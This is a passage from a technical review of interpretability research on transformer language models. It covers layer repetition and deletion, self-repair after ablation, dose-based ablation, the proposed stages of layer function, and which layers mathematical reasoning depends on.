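The extra pass helps in every row, but by only one or two points in the standard model. It also makes each forward pass longer, so part of the gain may come from the added computation. These are small models with low GSM8K scores, and the experiment doesn't show what a much larger standard model would gain.

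Repeating single layers is not always harmful either. Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a group of five twice in a row, so that repeating layers 5 to 7, for example, would give 5-5-6-6-7-7. When the group was in the second half of the network, the final prediction consistently became more concentrated on a few tokens. This shows greater confidence, not necessarily greater accuracy, but repeating layers at about 80 to 90 per cent of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores. Late layers may sharpen a prediction the model has already formed, in which case running them again would sharpen it further. Repeating certain layers also slightly improved some of the tabular models, such as LimiX-16M and TabPFN(v1).

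Balef and colleagues trained a small tabular model to use one layer repeatedly. They compared a version with six distinct layers, a version with a single layer, and a version that ran a single layer up to six times during both training and use. The single layer without repetition did clearly worse than the other two. The repeated layer performed almost identically to the six distinct layers with about a fifth of the parameters. In this model, the additional depth helped because it allowed more steps of computation, and those steps didn't need different weights. The experiment shows that a layer can successfully process its own output if it has learned to do so. But the architecture was small and still falls short of the best tabular models, so the experiment doesn't establish that a language model could replace its layers in the same way.

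### Removing the layers that hurt a task

Deleting layers can even raise a model's accuracy on a task. In *TELL-TALE*, by Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), a method called TALE searches for the best layers to remove for a particular task. It skips each layer in turn, measures accuracy on a validation set of 500 to 1,500 examples, and permanently removes the layer whose absence gives the highest score. It repeats this with the remaining layers until accuracy falls below a set threshold. TALE never changes the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the search takes one to two hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

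Removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy from 39.0 to 59.0 per cent on GSM8K-Hard, a set of GSM8K problems with more than five premises each. Gains elsewhere were often much smaller. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Llama gained 1.6 points and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 6.3.

Researchers inflate the best candidate's score if they report it on the same examples they used to choose it. With 500 examples and a true accuracy of 39 per cent, the top scorer among 32 equally good candidates would score about four or five points too high if their errors were independent. Selection could therefore easily produce a gain of 1.6 points, but not one of 20. Naim and colleagues report that their improvements persist across other data splits and random seeds, which is reassuring for the larger ones.

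Even a real gain of 20 points doesn't show that the deleted layer was interfering with mathematical reasoning. The intact model has all the weights of the shortened one, so the ability was already there in some form. The layer may have disrupted the reasoning itself, or it may have affected something more superficial, such as how long the model writes before it answers or whether it states the answer in the expected format. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the two models' written solutions or count how many of the intact model's errors contain a correct calculation.

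### Does a deletable layer do anything?

A model may use a layer even if it performs well without it. Lad and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov and colleagues, among the evidence that researchers can remove a substantial share of attention heads and MLPs with minimal loss of accuracy, though whether the loss is minimal depends on what they measure.

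Agreement on single tokens makes the loss from removing layers look small. If a shortened model picks the same token as the intact one at 95 per cent of positions, and the disagreements are independent, it will reproduce a 100-token solution exactly only 0.6 per cent of the time. At 72 per cent agreement, it will reproduce even a ten-token answer less than 4 per cent of the time. Many of the altered solutions will still be correct, because there are many ways to write a solution. But a long calculation gives the model many chances to make a mistake it can't undo, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one good choice.

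The results by task fit this explanation. When Naim and colleagues removed layers one after another, accuracy held up longer on ARC-Easy and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A single deletion helped most on GSM8K-Hard, a mathematics set, but accuracy there peaked earlier and then fell faster. Someone who tested only MMLU would conclude that the model had many spare layers and would miss what those layers contribute to calculation.

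Another common shortcut is to look for layers that barely change the residual stream and assume that removing them will do little harm. Naim and colleagues tested this by running TALE with cosine similarity, instead of task accuracy, as the criterion for choosing layers. On ARC-Easy, removing two layers this way cut Llama's accuracy from 79.5 to 58.5 per cent. Choosing layers by their effect on general text prediction caused similar drops. A small change can still have a large total effect if later layers depend on it.

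The effects of deleting individual layers don't simply add up, because two layers may supply the same signal. Lad and colleagues removed only one layer at a time, so we can't infer from their figures how many layers a model could lose at once. TALE retests every remaining layer after each removal to account for the layers already gone. Even so, Naim and colleagues found cases where removing a certain number of layers was best and removing one more caused a sharp drop in performance. That number varied from task to task.

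Retraining a model after deleting layers makes the results harder to interpret. Pruning, the removal of parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs, often includes further training to repair the damage. If the shortened network then performs well, the remaining layers can learn to do the missing work, but the deleted layers may still have been useful in the original model. Experiments without retraining are therefore better evidence about the original model, and those with retraining are more useful for judging how much depth the task requires.

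Even the tendency for late layers to matter least may come more from standard training than from the Transformer architecture. Kapl and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure how accurately a model could answer a variable-tracking problem if it stopped at each layer. In the standard model, accuracy levelled off well before the last layer. In grown and looped models that passed tokens through the same number of layers, accuracy kept improving until later layers, and the output also depended more on later layers. Removing the last third of the layers would probably do much less harm to the standard model than to the grown and looped ones.

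## Do other components compensate for a removed one?

If a model still answers correctly after losing an attention head, it may not have needed that head, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. When it happens, ablation understates what the removed component contributed in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the ablated component's direct effect:

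self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has raised the logit by 0.3. This increase is the self-repair, calculated as −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Removing a component can lower the correct logit by the same amount in very different networks. Suppose component A adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later component B takes A's output as part of its input. B might be a backup that adds 0.7 only when A is missing. Or B might oppose A, always subtracting 70 per cent of whatever A adds. In both cases, removing A lowers the logit by 0.3.

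| Role of B | B in the intact network | Output of the intact network | B without A | Output without A | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opposition | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Removing A causes a net drop of 0.3 in both networks, and the self-repair is 0.7 in both. But only the backup starts doing something new, since the opposing component was already active before the ablation and stops subtracting because A's output is gone. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine B in the intact network or weaken A gradually.

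### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like the earlier one in which Mary gives John an apple, where the model has to supply the recipient's name. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The usual score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the score averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

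Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Mary" has already appeared, and others use that signal to stop later heads from attending to "Mary". At the last position, three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to names but lower those names' logits, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

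Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences with three unrelated names. When they removed the name movers, other heads in the last layers started copying the correct name. They called these heads backup name movers because the heads don't normally do this job in the task. Ablating one component at a time can also understate the importance of the MLPs. Removing any one MLP except the first left performance good, but removing all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

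The backup heads probably do more than compensate for removed heads. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the same heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. The heads also start copying names on IOI if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the name movers, which mostly come earlier, usually act on it first.

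Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation of self-repair based on the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the prediction and many components reduce whatever error remains in it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of normal operation, since a later head that can supply a missing name would do so whenever the name was still missing. The explanation fits some heads badly, such as those that just copy information from the previous token, which don't seem to get repaired.

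### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. One prompt is about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and the correct answer is baseball.

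For each prompt, they took the intact model's most likely next token and measured the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP on that token's logit. They then replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP with its output on another prompt and measured all the direct effects again. A single replacement gave noisy results, so they used 15 for each ablation.

In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute substantially more, as when layer 20 compensated for the loss of layer 18, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the leading token but lowered it less after the ablation, so the logit was higher than the loss of the attention layer alone would predict. Both patterns in the table therefore seemed to occur in the same model.

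Across all the prompts, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit when the ablated attention layer was in the middle of the network. Attention changes contributed more to the response in earlier layers, while MLP changes contributed more in later ones. After ablations at layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the leading token less than before.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain backup heads, since it randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors networks that tolerate failures. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because their model compensated for removed components despite being trained without dropout. If the compensating components are doing their normal work, a network could compensate for damage that never occurs in use without having been trained to handle it.

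### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Earlier evidence came from selected tasks, and Rushing and Nanda extended it to general text. In several model families, they used resample ablation, replacing an individual head's output with its output on unrelated text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

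Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length after centring. If an ablation shortens the stream, the scale falls to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer with nothing but the normalisation after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

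Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. With no change in scale it would have fallen by 0.5, so the two per cent change offsets almost half of the loss.

This happens because a head that strongly supports the correct token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M contributed most, the scale fell in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Averaged across many layers, normalisation restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn against reading this as a precise estimate. They capped the percentage for each token between 0 and 100 because the uncapped ratios were often extreme.

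They also found individual MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in directions that largely cancelled out, so a few opposing neurons explain only part of the compensation.

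### An ablation as a dose

Removing a component shows what the network does at full strength and after one kind of damage, with nothing in between. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, instead vary the damage gradually. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study. If a is the component's value on the prompt they are testing and a′ its value on the partner prompt, then

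midpoint m = (a + a′)/2

contrast D = a′ − a

dose of a replacement value v = 2(m − v)/D

At a dose of +1 the component keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes the midpoint, and at −1 it takes the partner's value. Lowering the dose from +1 to 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, and lowering it further reverses that signal.

The earlier component outputs 9 for a singular subject and 11 for a plural one, so the midpoint is 10. The contrast is 11 − 9 = 2 for the singular sentence and 9 − 11 = −2 for the plural one.

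| Replacement | Value (singular, plural) | Dose (singular) | Dose (plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 11 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite class | 11, 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | +10 | −10 |

Zero ablation makes the singular signal ten times stronger in a singular sentence and gives a plural sentence an equally strong singular signal, so it doesn't remove the signal in either case.

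Even mean ablation can give an extreme dose when a pair's contrast is small. For a pair with values of 10.4 and 10.6, replacing 10.4 with a mean of 10 gives a dose of 2(10.5 − 10)/0.2 = +5. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation of one name mover in GPT-2 Small gave doses outside −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of pairs. This variation could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

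Ahmad and colleagues' main experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of the core and measured how much other units contributed to the correct verdict. These units were neurons and directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

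To measure a unit's contribution E, they replaced its activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, where the core has received the same dose, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the correct answer fell. They propose that

E = own + gain × dose,

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and "gain" is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Units with a negative gain are called counterweights and those with a positive gain relays. One neuron in Mistral, for example, has an own value of −0.393 and a gain of −0.398. The equation puts its contribution at −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at −1. Someone who measured it only before and after an ablation might conclude that it had come to the model's rescue, but its rule never changed.

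Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5, where they explained between 65 per cent (Mistral) and 91 per cent (Llama) of the variation.

They repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers in layer 9 as the core. The published circuit has ten heads in later layers. Seven of them followed the equation, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. A negative name mover had by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, while the next largest was −0.13. Earlier research had already shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting.

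### New activity or existing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a passive release of couplings already present in the intact model. The shape of the response is central to their argument. As the damage increased, the compensating component's contribution followed a fairly straight line. If the component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

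The evidence for a straight-line response is weaker than the count of 68 suggests, because a unit counted if its gain was reliably different from zero, whether or not its response was straight. The test doses also lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should predict well, and a quadratic curve had less than a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was small, but the experiment doesn't show that the response is linear. The response levels off outside the range from −1 to +1, so the equation can't predict the effect of a dose of ten.

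The way they measured contributions also biases the results towards a straight line. Suppose a neuron is inactive when the core's value is below the midpoint, and above it activates in proportion to the excess. On a statement where the core's value is normally below the midpoint, the neuron activates only when the dose becomes negative. But the core's value on the partner statement is always the mirror image, so the neuron is active there whenever it is inactive here. The measured contribution depends on the difference between the two activations, which changes linearly with the dose although neither activation does on its own. The GPT-2 experiment avoids this problem by taking the replacement activation from the unaltered model, though its criterion for following the equation still allowed a quadratic term as large as the linear one.

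A negative gain doesn't always mean that a component opposes the correct answer, either. One attention direction in Mistral has an own value of +0.302 and a gain of −0.083. It supports the correct answer in both conditions, contributing about +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 when the core's signal is gone, which is close to what most people would call a backup. For the backup name movers, the dose experiment shows that the response grows gradually as the name movers' signal weakens, but not that these heads opposed the correct name beforehand.

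The evidence for existing opposition is strongest for the negative name mover in GPT-2 and for the neurons whose contributions were clearly negative before any intervention. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out components that are unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and activate only after an ablation. Their paper is a recent preprint, and its main results come from one true/false task and from units chosen for their vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different elsewhere.

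The disagreement over normalisation comes mostly from a difference in method. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated activity, and their 30 per cent is a share of that head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which doesn't shorten the residual stream the way removing an output does. They put normalisation at no more than 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution, for three strongly responding units in three models, and say that this result doesn't carry over to deletion.

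Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these sources of repair together on IOI. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the correct name, and found 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 0.32 of this, only about a third, by suppressing it less. The net response of all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 is not necessarily all new activity, because it includes any reduction in opposition from components outside the small group of suppressing heads.

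### How much an ablation understates

The amount of repair may depend heavily on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the score ended slightly above its original value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the score still fell by 0.38 logits. Someone judging importance by the drop in score would conclude that the heads mattered only in the larger model, although their direct contributions were the same in both.

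Part of the reason is that the small model had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally took away about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in the middle layers and rely on later heads to correct the excess. In the four smaller models, the logit lens shows the preference for the correct name rising above its final level and then falling, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. This is only a correlation, and the whole comparison uses one templated task. The trend also appeared beyond zero ablation, when Gupta and colleagues left the heads in place and rounded their weights to 4-bit precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the score then rose overall with size, from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest. But when they removed half of the attention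 heads at random, repair didn't fall steadily with size.

Components can also be compensating even when the net repair is small. In a second test on the 12-billion-parameter model, removing heads that contributed 0.85 logits lowered the score by 0.58. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads at their original outputs, and the score fell by 0.88. The backup heads had therefore been preventing about 0.30 logits of damage, even though the summed change in direct effect across all the responding heads was only 0.07. Holding later components fixed gives a better idea of what the removed heads contributed, but it creates combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

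Incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when an ablation understates their effect. Understated effects are more likely to cause errors about borderline components or functions that many heads share.

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, are an example. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of models' gain from repeated context, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 connected heads eliminated 97.1 per cent of the gain, while removing 443 of the remaining heads eliminated 2.9 per cent. The heads that survived the smaller ablation may have increased their contribution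 afterwards, or they may already have been performing the same function. Both would produce the same drop in performance, so distinguishing them requires comparing the surviving heads' outputs before and after the ablation.

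## What do early, middle and late layers each do?

An ablation score measures how much worse a model performs without a layer, but doesn't show what the layer was doing. To find out, researchers combine ablation with other evidence, such as which tokens attention heads attend to and which tokens a neuron makes more likely. Lad and colleagues did this across sixteen models and proposed that a prediction develops in four stages.

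They first compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores two layers as similar if inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers fell into blocks of neighbours that were similar to each other. These blocks suggest that the layers divide into phases, but they don't show what happens in each phase or that there are exactly four.

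| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve while the logit lens stays uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | Uncertainty falls and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
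| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help and settles the probabilities | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply and MLP outputs grow |

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. A single layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths because the stages describe averages. Lad and colleagues presented the scheme as a framework in the preprint, but in the abstract of the conference version they call it a hypothesis and rename the last stage "residual calibration".

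### From tokens to features

Tokenization often splits a word into pieces that mean little on their own. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model received as "Libert" and "arian". Elhage and colleagues, who trained that model, found neurons that responded to the whole word and named the process de-tokenization.

Lad and colleagues looked for attention heads that help join the pieces of a word by giving models two sets of 16-token sequences. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "refurbishments". One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first, a pattern that didn't appear in the other set. This head can bring information about the start of a word to its end, where later layers can process the word as a unit.

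Attention in early layers also goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that this decline in local attention doesn't necessarily mean the model has stopped integrating context, because later heads may attend further back or to a broader set of tokens.

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Even at the best layers, it was only a little over 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

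At the same depths, the logit lens gave predictions with high entropy, meaning that they spread probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the features are present before the model uses them to choose a token. Some of the entropy may come from the lens itself, because the unembedding can fail to decode early layers.

### Forming and adjusting a prediction

Around the midpoint of the network, the entropy of the logit lens prediction starts to fall and the prediction approaches the model's final one. Lad and colleagues link this change to certain MLP neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction. They multiplied this direction by the unembedding matrix to get the neuron's direct effect on every logit.

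A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, so the distribution of its effects across tokens has heavy tails (high kurtosis) and is skewed to the right. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few tokens, so its distribution also has heavy tails but is skewed to the left.

Across the sixteen models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become more common in later layers, until suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Lad and colleagues propose that the prediction neurons act as an ensemble, with many components supporting the same output. This would help explain why deleting one middle layer does so little damage. However, they classify neurons by their weights alone, which captures the direct effect a neuron can have on the logits but not how often it is active or what it does through later layers.

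The evidence for the last stage is the rise in suppression neurons, the growing MLP outputs, and the earlier finding that repeating late layers concentrates the prediction on fewer tokens. "Sharpening" may be too narrow a name for this stage. Joshi et al. (2025) found that, on MMLU, later layers of several open-weight models adjust the model's confidence after its answer has stabilized. They improved calibration without reducing accuracy by altering activations along a particular direction in the residual stream. Calibration means matching confidence to accuracy, which can require lowering confidence, so these findings fit the newer name, "residual calibration", better than "sharpening".

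### A change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues divide the network more simply, into two halves. Their main results come from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems. They found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models, and the conference version of their paper adds OLMo 2.

In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's output was a fairly steady fraction of the length of the residual stream. The fraction dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal because the stream grows with depth, and most developers train with weight decay, which penalises the larger weights late layers would need to keep up. But the stream's gradual growth doesn't easily explain a sudden drop.

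The direction of the layers' outputs changed at about the same depth. The earliest layers mostly strengthened what was already in the residual stream, but the rest of the first half tended to oppose it, as if erasing information. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened the stream again.

To find out which layers depend on which, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with layer s skipped. They then compared what each later layer l contributed in the two runs. If h is the normal stream and h̄ the stream after the skip,

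relative change = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h̄(l+1) − h̄(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Suppose layer l normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference is (0, 3), so the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that layer l contributed exactly the same as before.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest value over all positions and prompts because a layer may matter only in rare cases. A high maximum could therefore come from a single token, but a low one is good evidence that one layer had little effect on another in these ten problems.

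Skipping a layer strongly affected what later layers contributed if the layer was in the first half of the model, but much less if it was in the second half. The late layers still mattered just as much as the early ones for the output probabilities, so they seem to work largely independently, each making its own adjustment to the prediction.

Csordás and colleagues found some exceptions with a more local test, in which they removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer without letting the change spread further. In a few pairs of layers, not always close together, the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one. Some of these effects connected different tokens, as induction heads do.

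### The current token and later ones

Skipping a layer at every position changes both the prediction at each token and the information available to later tokens. To separate these effects, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer up to and including a chosen position in the text, then measured the effects only at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top, and affected later predictions much less than first-half layers did. The abstract omits this distinction, but the smaller effect on output predictions it mentions applies to later tokens, not the current one.

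The architecture accounts for part of this result. Each layer's attention computes keys and values from the stream entering that layer. What layer 60 adds to the stream at one position can therefore reach later positions only through attention in layers 61 to 80, and what layer 80 adds can't reach them at all. Late layers have fewer opportunities to affect later tokens in any Transformer of this kind. But this alone would produce a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle.

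When a model generates text, late layers can also affect later tokens by changing which token the model writes. That token becomes part of the input, and every layer then processes it. Suppose a model would normally write "7 + 5 = 12, and 12 × 3 = 36". If skipping a late layer makes it write 13 instead of the first 12, it may then multiply 13 by 3 and get the wrong answer.

Csordás and colleagues' experiment excludes this route because both runs use the same text. Even if skipping the layer would have made the model write 13, the text still contains 12, so the model can still predict 36. A late layer can therefore have almost no effect on later tokens in this test and still determine which later tokens the model writes during generation.

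To Csordás and colleagues, it seems wasteful for a model to use half its layers to refine a distribution when only the top few probabilities usually matter. But a small refinement can matter when the top two tokens have similar probabilities. In the example, a slight change in the logits could decide between 12 and 13, while a much larger change among unlikely tokens would make no difference.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

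Within a single forward pass, a layer can use only results that earlier layers have computed. If a model solved a problem by combining intermediate results, it would have to perform later steps in later layers, so problems with more steps should use more of its layers.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B with a method they call residual erasure. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over GSM8K examples and positions, leaving the other tokens unchanged. They then measured the largest resulting change in the output probabilities at the answer tokens. Repeating this at each layer shows how deep into the network the model's predictions still depend on the information at that position.

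In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and erasing them later had little effect. The numbers for later steps stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for earlier steps. The results were less clear for a question that required two facts in sequence, but here too the second half of the network showed no sign of useful intermediate computation. These are individual examples, and the method can miss calculation in late layers. Once attention has copied the numbers to the position that produces the answer, erasing the originals has no effect, even if late layers are still calculating with the copies.

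A broader test used what Csordás and colleagues call the depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

e(l) is the measured importance of layer l, so d is an average layer number weighted by importance. If layers 1, 2 and 3 have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, d is 1.5, and reversing the importances raises it to 2.5.

The score didn't increase with difficulty on MATH, a set of mathematics problems labeled by difficulty level, or with the number of facts needed on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a known number of facts in sequence. Both tests used 20 random examples at each level.

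That is evidence against a large shift towards later layers, though 20 examples could miss a small one. The score also counts only effects on future positions, so it would miss any extra work that late layers do for the current token. A difficult problem may also need more written steps, none of them deeper than a step in an easy problem. Csordás and colleagues similarly argue that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, lets the model combine intermediate results through the text instead of within the residual stream.

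The lack of deeper processing may also depend on training. Csordás and colleagues trained standard Transformers and MoEUTs, which share weights across layers, on generated mathematics problems. In a test with four examples, all the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation. A fine-tuned Llama model didn't do this on most examples.

The models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers on it than those trained to predict both the question and the answer, probably because they didn't have to model questions that no calculation could predict. On a set of longer multiplication and division problems, training only on the answer raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent and the standard Transformer's from 41 to 48 per cent.

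### Are deeper models stretched versions of shallow ones?

Additional layers could perform new kinds of computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by comparing the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller model to each layer of the larger one, then divided the length of the prediction error by the length of the target vector.

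The maps from the smaller model's layers to the larger model's worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model had added layers that did something entirely new, those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one.

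However, even the best match between two layers may be poor. The part of the activation that the map fails to predict could include new computation, and even if that part is small, it could strongly affect later layers. Depth also seems useful in practice. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models generally performed better, and depth remained a significant predictor of performance after Csordás and colleagues controlled for other factors related to scale.

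### Layers that mathematics depends on

At least one late layer is critical for mathematics, which would be unexpected if late layers only made many small, independent adjustments. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer in turn from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting its weights to zero. They tested the base models and three kinds of post-trained variant: those trained to follow instructions, those trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and those trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

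Apart from the earliest layers, the most important were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, counting from 0. Removing critical layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems, by 60 to 80 per cent. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. Removing the earliest layers left the models unable to write coherent text.

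The same layers stayed critical in the post-trained variants and across all five difficulty levels. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes which layers matter for mathematics and that later training largely preserves this structure. However, post-training could change what a layer computes even if the layer remains essential.

Qwen's text was still fluent without layer 23, so the layer isn't necessary for language in general. But the mathematics answers are also longer than the trivia answers, which gives them more room for mistakes. Their length could also explain why layer 23, the twenty-fourth of 28, is so important even if late layers barely affect later tokens directly, since the layer may determine tokens that the rest of the solution depends on.

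Nepal and colleagues also looked for a change in the activations at these depths. They clustered the token vectors in a prompt at each layer and compared the clusters with those at the first layer using normalised mutual information, which ranges from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. With mathematics prompts, the score fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. It changed little with trivia prompts.

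The researchers conjecture that the critical layers combine tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators, which earlier layers had grouped separately. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it used only one long prompt per task, containing 14 mathematics problems or 20 trivia questions.

### The same layer under different tests

A layer can look dispensable or essential depending on how researchers score the model's answers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities the model gave to the available answers, and the third had it write an answer.

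In tests that compared probabilities, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused substantial drops in performance. Tests based on probabilities can therefore make a shortened model look more capable than it is in use.

The pattern also depends on the task. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

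| Test | Type of answer | Largest drop in accuracy | Where removal does damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | Choice | Up to 30 points | Early layers |
| Key-value retrieval (finding the value paired with a key) | Choice | Up to 80 points | First few layers |
| MathQA (mathematics) | Choice | Up to 6 points | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Written solution | 60 points or more | Early and middle layers |

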